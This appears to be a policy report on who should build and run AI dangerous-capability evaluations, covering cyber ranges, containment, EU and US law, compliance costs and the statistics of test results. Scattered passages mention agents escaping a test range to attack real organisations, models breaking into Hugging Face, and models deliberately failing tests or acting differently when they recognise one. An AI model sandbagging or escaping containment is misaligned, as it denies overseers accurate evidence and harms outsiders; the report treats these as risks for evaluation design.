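The other four criteria concern the method: how much access to a model the builder needs, how much the work costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily others can verify that the test works. Tailoring prompts and tools to one model requires special access, but writing a set of questions doesn't, because the questions can be used with any model. Testing an open-weight model can also require deeper access, because attackers will be able to retrain the model and evaluators have to try the same. Evaluators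 may sometimes want to test a closed model this way too, because its parameters might leak.

A decision-maker first rules out builders who lack the necessary access, money, skills or clearance, then chooses among the rest based on their speed and independence. If a builder's interests conflict with the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body would notice that a test didn't work, and how soon.

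The first step rules out almost nobody for the forty practice servers in the accountancy example, because the flaws are old and public and the builder doesn't need any particular model. A developer could probably finish soonest, but it would benefit from a low score, and so from servers that are unrealistically hard to break into. A regulator could hire a security specialist to attack the servers and would learn within days whether they were fair. It could therefore accept the developer's servers if time was short, and otherwise pay a university to build them.

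### Three examples

Building a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon takes rare skills and possibly classified information. Evaluators would also need deep access to the model to draw out everything it can do. Thurnherr and colleagues think government institutes should build this test themselves, because government weapons experts can contribute their knowledge without letting it leak.

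Thurnherr and colleagues reach a different answer for a test of whether a model helps people develop biological weapons by supplying unclassified information. Evaluators would measure this with an uplift study, which requires expertise in biology but no special access to the model. The potential harm is still very large, and a model could help in many ways. They want governments to fund several third parties, and perhaps to require developers to build some tests that others can verify. They assume that an uplift study would be fairly cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process. The design may be cheap, but recruiting and supervising participants is expensive, so a small grant might pay for designing the study but not for running it.

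The same groups should build evaluations for cyber misuse as for unclassified biology, because people inside and outside government have the expertise and most of the information is unclassified. One example of a cyber misuse evaluation is a test in which evaluators try to get harmful help from a model using only its ordinary inputs and outputs.

Secrecy and access to the model explain why the answers differ for the three dangers, since all three are severe. A non-profit and its partners built the Virology Capabilities Test and then restricted access to it themselves, which fits the recommendation for unclassified biology. But the framework doesn't weight its criteria, so two officials could apply it to the same test and disagree about, say, whether urgency outweighs a conflict of interest. Staff of SecureBio, Apollo Research and AISI co-wrote the memo, and all three organizations have an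 interest in how governments divide this work.

### How other industries divide the work

The framework adapts earlier research on auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing when an industry could do great harm to outsiders, when the risks are uncertain, when claims are expensive to verify and when auditors handle sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices in telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies mainly check the auditors.

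The researchers rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven factors. These were the four conditions above plus public attention, market concentration and how specialised the auditors' skills are.

| Industry | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Finance | 1.5 |
| Accounting | 1.43 |
| Telecommunications devices | 1.43 |
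| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

The range for AI runs from just above finance to beyond nuclear plants, so a government that thinks catastrophic misuse is unlikely could use the table to justify private auditing, while one that thinks it likely could use it to justify an arrangement like aviation's. Stein and colleagues also state that they only describe how industries work, and don't measure whether the arrangements are effective or show that these factors caused them.

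Their evidence is more relevant to running and interpreting tests than to building them, because they expect every type of auditor could help with development. They recommend that public bodies directly handle tests involving critical risks, sensitive information and deep access to models. Private evaluators could run simple benchmarks under public supervision.

Direct involvement requires many staff. American public bodies had roughly 1,800 auditing staff for aviation and 1,200 for medical devices, but fewer than 30 for telecommunications devices. Stein and colleagues estimate very roughly that a country such as the United States would need hundreds for AI. AISI, with over 100 technical staff, is closer to that than most. The need may fall with time. In aviation, healthcare and several other industries, public bodies used what they learned to write more standard guidelines, and private auditors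 later took over some of the work.

### A demanding cyber range in 2026

The memo's cyber example uses an ordinary model interface and mostly public information. A cyber range like Zero Energy, AISI's hardest, takes much more work to build, and the eight criteria favour different builders.

| Criterion | What a demanding range requires | Builders it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Experienced network attackers and defenders | Governments with contractors, developers |
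| Sensitive information | Little that is classified, but run records can contain working attacks | Anyone who can keep the records secure |
| Urgency | High, because models can soon outgrow a range | Firms with networks ready to adapt |
| Incentives | Most victims of an attack would be strangers to the developer | Governments and non-profits |
| Model access | Capable models without misuse filters, to check the difficulty | Developers, governments with agreements |
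| Cost | Months of specialist work | Governments, developers, the richest non-profits |
| Technical skills | Building tools for agents and getting the most out of them | Developers, AISI, METR |
| Ease of verification | Outsiders can confirm a break-in easily, but not that the network is realistic | Builders without a stake in the score |

Developers and governments could clearly build a range, and a non-profit might be able to if it had enough money and a company's cooperation. A government working with contractors seems most suitable, because developers benefit from a low score and could make a range unrealistically hard in ways that outsiders would have trouble noticing.

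AISI made the same choice when it brought in SpecterOps for Zero Energy. The two had worked together before: SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in earlier research. The firm advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, builds others to order, and hosts them for its customers. Although the page is marketing, it suggests that anyone who can pay, including a non-profit, can buy the skills and equipment.

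*AgentCyberRange* (2026) shows that an organisation outside government can build ranges too. Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, a research group that specialises in third-party evaluation, contributed to it. The open project combines attacks on websites with attacks that spread through company-like networks. Its software sets up the ranges, runs the models, records what they do and checks whether they succeeded. Models completed a significant share of the tasks, found some flaws outside the benchmark, and changed their attack code to get past defences.

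Zero Energy probably cost far more to build than to use. If six people had worked on it for the full five months, at $500,000 a year each, their time would have cost $1.25 million. Twelve runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median cost of $168, would come to about $2,000. Evaluators could therefore save a lot of money by sharing one range.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that AISI's older range, The Last Ones, groups its steps into nine milestones leading to the theft of data from a protected database. Publishing such a list would let outsiders check a claimed result stage by stage, but a developer could also use it to plan training.

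### Does containment move the work to governments?

The framework has no criterion for the danger of running the test. Evaluators could count containment as a cost, but most costs fall on the organisation that does the work, while an agent that gets into the wrong network harms somebody else. Every potential builder therefore needs to meet a containment requirement before anyone chooses between them.

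This condition would exclude some grant-funded groups that could have run a cyber test a few years ago. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took nearly 43 hours, so people would have to be ready to stop a run at any time of night. A university team of three or four can't do that for long.

Government ownership doesn't make a test safe, though. In July 2026, AISI had a security team but took three days to notice that agents were acting against real people and organisations. A well-funded non-profit or a security firm with better controls would have been a safer host at the time.

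A group can also design a range in one place and run powerful models on it in another. The separation is imperfect, since designers may not discover a mistake like Zero Energy's misconfigured router until a model exploits it. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to develop their tests on open models and then transfer them to closed ones. Evaluators can do that development without a company's permission, but they still need containment, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can now carry out serious attacks too.

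Because realistic cyber tests need containment, they will probably be run in a few secure facilities, though others could still do much of the design. A government could help by letting outside builders run their tests in its facilities. This would add to the support that Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, in which governments negotiate access to models for third-party evaluators, so that they depend less on the companies, and take on some of the evaluators' legal liability for a few years. Most question sets don't need containment, since a model answering a multiple-choice question can't attack anyone.

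### A standards body that developers pay for

Developers have the money, skills and models that other builders lack. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes using those resources through a shared American standards body. He compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. Industry would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

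The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model above certain scores as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Government agencies and the US National Labs would work with the body on tests relevant to national security.

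Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every three months and replace any that are saturated. At first it would develop them in consultation with the leading developers, so companies would help write the tests that their own models had to take. Later it would write held-out tests of its own. Hassabis doesn't say whether the body would publish its results, so the government and developers could have comparable scores for every leading model without the public seeing them.

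Taylor objects that the plan "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". That is too strong for the original version, which had federal oversight, independent board members and a role for government laboratories, but most of the money would still come from the companies. Suppose three of them each paid 30% of a $100 million budget. If membership were voluntary, a company that disliked a result could leave, and the body would lose $30 million. If the law made membership compulsory and fixed the fees, the company would have to keep paying, so the body could offend it without losing that money.

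Brokers have less freedom to leave, because the law requires most American brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would have overseen the new AI body. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulator, but would need new expertise to tell whether a biological test was any good.

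Finance may also be the wrong industry to copy. It scored only 1.5 on Stein and colleagues' scale, far below aviation and nuclear plants, where public bodies do much more of the auditing themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the aviation model and wants a federal agency that could block a release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. Axios adds that a complex certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the largest companies. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most of these smaller developers until they build a very capable model.

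In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, and argued that early design choices would determine whether it worked. The administration drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

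OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the body would have no government oversight and would start by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them.

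Taylor's criticism fits this version much better, because it keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops the government supervisor, and no law would require developers to join. The body would also certify the auditors who check its own members. It could still help by agreeing on common test conditions, which would make developers' results easier to compare, but it shouldn't have the final say on whether a member's model is dangerous.

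Taylor's alternative is a public tier of evaluations at CAISI. Developers would no longer control the tests, but the tests would depend on officials. A public tier and an industry body would be vulnerable to different pressures, so a government could reasonably support both, as long as each had to publish its methods and results.

### Dividing the work

Another option is to divide the work by type of organisation. Governments would hold the sensitive tests, non-profits would maintain the public ones, and academics would check both. This fits Thurnherr and colleagues' examples fairly well. Governments can protect classified biological information and contain realistic cyberattacks, while non-profits can keep question sets and simpler hacking tasks open to everyone.

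The private organisations SecureBio and Scale AI already hold restricted questions, and AISI, a government body, publishes software that anyone can use. It would therefore be better to divide the parts of each test between different kinds of organisation than to give whole subjects to one kind. A government might hold the run records of a virology test while a non-profit published the method and harmless sample questions. Someone else would also have to review regularly what is withheld, because officials who decide alone what counts as sensitive have little reason to release anything.

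The arrangement would fail if governments stopped publishing, as the United States partly did in June 2026, or if companies stopped giving them models. Britain and the United States could reduce the first risk if each held a version of the most important tests and had the right to publish separately. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could build and run critical tests for other governments. That would save money, but a country that relied on another's institute would lose its information if the host government decided to stop sharing it.

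Public tests could fail in less obvious ways. Donors like to fund new benchmarks, but a non-profit also has to repair broken tasks, check for contamination and replace tests that have become too easy. If a grant covers only construction, the test may seem sound for a year or two while its scores become meaningless. Funders could set aside part of each grant for maintenance and agree in advance on the score at which they will pay for a harder version.

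Academic checking is the weakest part of the plan, because academics can't check a secret test from its published score alone. They would need clearance, access to a sample of run records, and permission to publish their criticism. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies for busy periods. The same experts could review sensitive tests, but not ones they helped to build.

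*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends an independent body that would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and take away the credentials of those who fail. It also suggests measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose a government team and an academic team judge the same 20 models, and each team calls four dangerous. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But two teams that each picked four models at random would agree on 68% on average, so these teams did only a little better than chance. Both call the same two models dangerous, but they disagree about four others, and a regulator would want to know why.

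The public tests also have to give people some idea of the results they can't see. A government could run its secret test and a public one on the same ten models and publish how closely the two rankings match. This would reveal much less than publishing the secret scores. If the rankings match well, people can use the public test as a rough guide to the secret one. If the match gets worse over time, the public test has probably become saturated or contaminated, or the secret one now measures something different.

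Finally, dividing the work can leave some dangers untested, because each group might assume that another was covering chemical weapons, say, or persuasion. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that developers report which evaluations they have built or run, with a fuller version for public bodies, and perhaps register safety tests in advance. Governments and non-profits could add their own tests to the same register, without the sensitive details, so that funders could see which dangers had no good test.

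## How could regulators use public evaluations without a heavy compliance burden?

A regulator can read the score on a public test without asking the developer for anything. Whether the score is strong enough evidence to act on depends on the decision. Rough evidence is enough to warn hospitals about better hacking tools, because a false alarm does little harm, but a fine needs much stronger evidence because the developer will contest it.

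| Use | What the regulator decides | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Whether to strengthen public defences | A trend across several models, even if individual scores are rough |
| Checking a developer's claims | Whether to ask for an explanation | A repeat of the developer's test in similar conditions |
| Choosing models for closer scrutiny | Where to send its evaluators | A cheap test that misses few dangerous models, even if it flags some harmless ones |
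| Purchasing | Whether an agency should buy a model | Recent results for the version on sale |
| Enforcement | Whether to fine a developer or block a model | A repeatable result with run records, and proof that the developer broke a legal duty |

Public tests are most useful for choosing which models to examine closely. Suppose a regulator runs one on 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. The test flags nine of those ten, along with 18 of the 90 harmless models. A close examination takes four evaluators 20 business days, which comes to about $160,000 if each evaluator costs $500,000 a year. Examining only the 27 flagged models would cost $4.3 million, compared with $16 million for all 100, but it would miss one dangerous model.

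The same result would be a bad basis for fines, because two thirds of the flagged models are harmless. A regulator that fined all 27 developers would wrongly fine 18 of them.

Checking a developer's claims falls between these two uses. A regulator whose test of a model scores 45% where the developer reported 30% may have caught a misleading report, or may have given the model better tools. The regulator can reasonably ask the developer to explain the gap, but it shouldn't accuse the developer of dishonesty until both have run the test under the same conditions.

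### Why a high score is easier to act on

A model that breaks into a practice server has shown it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes test results as lower bounds on ability. A regulator knows that protections must handle at least what the model did in the test, but not how much more it could do.

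Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date. In one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator that had cleared the model based on the 5% result would have badly underestimated what it could do.

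To get from a low score to a finding of safety, a regulator has to accept three assumptions:

1. The evaluators considered every route to harm that an attacker could find.
2. A model that fails the test tasks can't cause the harm in some other way.
3. The evaluators brought out at least as much ability as an attacker could.

The accountancy example shows how the second assumption can fail. A model that can't break into the file server might still write an email that persuades the receptionist to reveal the password. If the three assumptions were independent, a regulator that was 90% confident in each could be only 73% confident that all three hold.

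Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to be better than the attackers. Evaluators can use versions of the model that don't refuse requests and train it specifically for the dangerous task, which ordinary users of a closed model can't do. They lose that advantage if the model is open-weight or stolen. The assumptions are much harder to defend for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no human has thought of or deliberately fail the test.

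A regulator that wants to exempt the next model because the current one scored low also has to assume that some milder, measurable skill will appear before the dangerous one, and that the gap between them will be long enough for evaluators to notice. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both skills might appear together.

High scores also need some checking, for cheating and for unrealistically weak defences. A few people can do that by studying one test, whereas nobody can search every possible way of using a model.

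Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list their assumptions and justify them. Writing the list would take little work. They would also have outside experts review it and let regulators stop development if the justifications were inadequate. That power would burden developers very heavily as long as several of the assumptions cannot be justified. A lighter rule could keep the list and the review without the power to stop development. It could instead bar developers from presenting a low score as proof of safety unless the experts accepted their justifications.

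### What European law requires

The EU has stronger testing powers than any American state. The AI Act's duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

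The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to test a model when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or when the office is investigating risks to the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access for these tests as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters and source code. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would help keep held-out tasks secret. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

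The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all worked with leading developers recently, so this safeguard could count against some of the people who know the models best.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A high score on a hacking test probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks and doesn't ban capable models. The score would help show an offence if the developer had ignored or hidden the danger.

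Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its findings. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file on the developer's behalf, but can't pass it on to the company. A developer could therefore challenge a held-out test without its own engineers seeing the tasks.

In practice, the AI Office starts with a much lighter method, technical discussions with developers, which it calls its first choice. It keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

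The office may not have the staff to do much more. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit holding these powers has 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030. If 12 of the 36 examined models full-time for 220 days a year, they could complete 33 examinations of the kind described above, just enough for the 27 flagged models.

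### An exemption that depends on test scores

Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which describes one way to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool. Developers that sign it agree to test their own models and to let independent evaluators test them too. The code allows two exceptions (European Commission, 2025).

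The first is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The developer has to show that the new model scores no higher, or only negligibly higher, on lightweight, up-to-date tests. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of harm or a materially greater risk. The earlier model must have had a full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

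A good public test could make this exemption easy to use and check, but a bad one would make it dangerous. A new model could be far more capable than an old one even if both score 99% on a saturated test. Small tests are also unreliable. If the old model solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 42, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is from about 12 percentage points worse to 16 points better. Under the code, developers should allow a wide safety margin for this kind of uncertainty.

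Because a low score would spare a developer the outside evaluation, the AI Office could repeat a few of the tests itself.

The second exception applies if a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also means outside testing will happen less often unless governments and donors pay to train more evaluators.

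The code also protects held-out tests by barring developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The office can ask for a detailed description of every evaluation and its results. Developers only have to publish summaries when publication is needed to assess or reduce a serious risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

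### American state laws and federal drafts

| Law or draft | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual audit from 1 January 2028 |
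| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Audits by organisations with a federal licence |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators need no licence |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve outside evaluators.

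New York's RAISE Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register and that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law.

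Illinois is the only state that will require an outside audit. The auditor will check a developer's compliance once a year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. Illinois's revenue threshold and maximum fines are the same as New York's (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

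A compliance audit is different from a dangerous-capability evaluation, though. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every hacking test it had promised, even if those tests were too easy. Daniel Didech, an Illinois lawmaker quoted by Rewind 93.5, was comfortable with the audit requirement because small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. An accounting firm can check whether a test took place and who approved the result, but it would probably need help to judge whether the evaluators had brought out a model's full hacking ability.

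The three state laws share most of their main duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, which for now seems more accurate than Skadden's description of them as a patchwork. States could reduce the burden further by accepting the same report, so that a developer didn't have to describe one test in three formats.

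The federal drafts differ on who should be allowed to evaluate. Under the Great American AI Act, large developers would have to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic's draft would require no licence, and would let the government block a model only if officials showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

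Licensing could keep out evaluators who are incompetent or too close to a developer. But a slow licensing office would make evaluators scarcer, and officials could threaten to revoke the licence of an evaluator who published unwelcome results. A reasonable compromise would be to require a licence only for audits that have legal consequences. A university or non-profit that runs a public test and publishes the score shouldn't need permission.

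### What each route would cost

Regulators can get evidence in four main ways, and each puts a different burden on the developer. Official cost estimates are hard to find. The EU's code suggests how much time an evaluation needs but doesn't estimate its cost, so the dollar figures below are illustrative.

| Route | What the developer has to do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A public body tests a released model | Almost nothing | Taxpayers |
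| A public body gets voluntary access before release | Supply a version without filters, answer questions and perhaps delay the release | Taxpayers for the testing, the developer for staff time and any delay |
| The law requires developers to publish test results | Write up the tests, remove sensitive details and have lawyers check the report | The developer |
| The law requires an outside audit | Hire an auditor, open its records and respond to the findings | The developer, and its customers if it raises prices |

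Once somebody has built a test, running it on a released model is cheap, as it was for Zero Energy. Many regulators could share the cost of building the test.

Voluntary access costs more, mostly because it may delay the model's release. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $10 million a week, a four-week wait postpones $40 million of revenue, which is 250 times the cost of a $160,000 examination. The real loss would be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the old model. Evaluators can avoid much of the delay by working while the developer runs its own final tests. The 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 also restricts how long a developer might have to wait.

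A duty to publish is a fairly light burden for a company that already runs good tests. Two employees working on the report for two months would cost about $167,000. The duty is a heavier burden for a company with no testing programme, but that company also has the most to explain. A company's lawyers may still prefer vague summaries, so the law would have to list what a report must contain.

Outside evaluation of every important danger would cost the most. The EU's code lists four: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. At $160,000 per evaluation, covering all four would cost $640,000 per model, or $3.2 million a year for a company that released five models a year. That is 0.64% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in New York and Illinois, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. It could be a serious expense for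 a start-up or a university, which is a good reason for the threshold. The EU's code instead lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for support.

The Illinois audit should cost less than this because it happens once a year for the whole company and may not involve new testing.

### What testing released models misses

The least burdensome route works only once a developer has released a model, so it misses accidents with models that a company is still testing or using internally. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, as Taylor notes. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

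A regulator that tests only public models could not have anticipated this. If developers had to report incidents, the regulator would learn of it sooner, but only after something had gone wrong.

Filters and refusals can also hide a released closed model's capabilities. A regulator might find that the public version breaks into 10% of the practice servers, when a version without those protections would break into 62%. The 10% is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer can do, but the 62% matters if criminals bypass the protections or a foreign government steals the model.

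Neither gap matters much for released open-weight models, so the lightest route is most reliable for them and least reliable for the most advanced closed models.

Regulators could learn more about developers' internal models without adding much work. They could ask the largest developers to run an agreed public test on their most capable internal model every three months, with its safeguards off, and report the score in confidence. Some developers would make little effort to get a high score, so regulators would also need the right to see the run records and repeat the test. Regulators would at least learn about a much stronger model before the public did.

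### Using government purchases

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Taylor calls federal purchasing "the fastest lever available", because American agencies buy a great deal of AI for logistics, health care and defence. An agency could require a seller to supply results from CAISI's proposed public tests, along with the methods and the margin of error. Taylor suggests starting with a few pilot contracts. A developer that didn't want to sell to the government could ignore the requirement.

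Taylor's model is FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST has run a validation programme for these modules since 1995. A company pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module, and the laboratory sends its report to the programme for review. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data have to use validated modules, so companies have a strong reason to pay for the tests. Taxpayers still bear part of the cost if the companies raise their prices.

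The programme also shows how a purchasing rule can cause delays. Companies have long complained about the queue for validation, and NIST has been trying to automate parts of the process. A certificate covers a specific version of a module, so even a security update can mean more testing. Taylor doesn't discuss these delays or estimate what validation costs, but he says AI developers release new systems every six months. If AI validation took a year, agencies would buy models two releases old, while attackers used the newest ones.

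Encryption is also easier to certify, because a laboratory can check whether a module carries out a known algorithm correctly. Dangerous capability isn't a defect in the way an incorrectly implemented algorithm is. An agency that defends networks may want a model that is very good at hacking, so a maximum permitted score would make little sense for it.

Agencies that buy AI models could require a complete and recent evaluation report, whatever the score. The report would cover the model both with and without its safeguards and name the people who ran the tests. An agency could buy the model as soon as the report was public, without waiting for a certificate, and other customers could read the report too. This requirement would reach only companies that sell to the government, so it would not affect a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download.

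### Increasing the burden only when the evidence does

A regulator doesn't have to choose one route for every model. It could begin with the cheapest and ask for more only when it had a reason:

1. A public body tests every major model on release, at public expense.
2. If a model scores above a published trigger, its developer supplies run records and a version without protections.
3. If the danger still looks serious, independent evaluators examine the model and the developer's safeguards.
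4. The regulator uses fines or restrictions if the developer withholds evidence or fails to deal with a danger it knows about.

For most developers, the process would end at the first step. In the example with 100 models, regulators would ask nothing further about 73 of them. Regulators would also rely on stronger evidence for more serious consequences, so no developer would lose money because of one rough score.

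The trigger is the weak point because developers could train their models to score just below it. The regulator could use a held-out test alongside the public one and examine some low-scoring models at random. Examining 15 of the 73 would give it about a one-in-five chance of finding the dangerous model that the public test missed. At $160,000 each, these checks would cost $2.4 million. Checking fewer models would cost less, but it would give developers less reason to worry about being caught.

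## What would academic researchers do with public evaluations?

A regulator can rely on a public test only if somebody has checked it. Academics could do much of this checking, since most of them neither sell AI models nor regulate them. They would do four kinds of work, each needing different material.

| Work | Question in the accountancy example | What evaluators have to release |
|---|---|---|
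| Replication | Does the model still succeed in 62% of attempts when somebody else runs the test? | Tasks, code and exact settings |
| Statistical analysis | How much of the 62% could be luck? | The result of every attempt at every server |
| Checking what a test predicts | Do models that break into practice servers also help amateurs break into real ones? | Tasks, and experts' judgments of how realistic they are |
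| Tracking trends | How fast are models improving? | Results for many models on the same version of the test |

### Repeating somebody else's test

Researchers who repeat the accountancy test and get 48% need to know why their result is lower. They may have used a different prompt or allowed the model less time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record the exact version of the model and the code, every setting, and the company that supplied the model. The supplier matters because several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and one may run a compressed copy that performs worse.

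Results will still vary somewhat even if everything matches. A model can give different answers to the same question even when its random sampling is switched off, partly because of how the supplier groups requests. The network advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and compare the results with published scores, so they find a faulty set-up before paying for a full run.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper involving AISI and CAISI, uses as its example a run of Cybench's 40 hacking exercises. The run used the version in AISI's open collection, so any reader can start from the same tasks and software. The paper also reports that the agents were told they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but not explicitly that they were being evaluated. Researchers repeating the test would want that detail, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a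 test.

### How little ten runs prove

Suppose model A completes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs and model B completes it in 3. Model A looks twice as good. Ten runs is realistic, since AISI gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true success rates are reasonably consistent with a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

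Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For model A, p is 0.6 and n is 10, which gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 31% to 83%. For model B the result is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%.

The two intervals overlap a great deal, but an interval for the difference between the models is more useful. A related formula gives a 95% interval from B being 12 percentage points better to A being 60 points better. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons, so the runs are weak evidence that A is better. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 60% and 30%.

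More runs on the same network would still reveal nothing about other networks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that could have been written.

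The difference could change a decision in the accountancy example. The model got into the ten reserved servers in 31 of 50 attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate on those ten servers is roughly 53% to 71%, because the only uncertainty is chance variation between attempts. For all servers of that kind, the interval is about 33% to 91%, because the evaluators may have happened to build ten easy ones. Only the first interval lies entirely above the 50% threshold. Extra attempts at the same servers would narrow that interval but hardly affect the second, which depends mostly on the number of servers tested.

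Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tried it on 22 leading AI models and three public tests, none of which measures dangerous capabilities. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower uncertainty intervals. However, the method makes more assumptions about the data, and its advantage depends on choosing a suitable statistical model.

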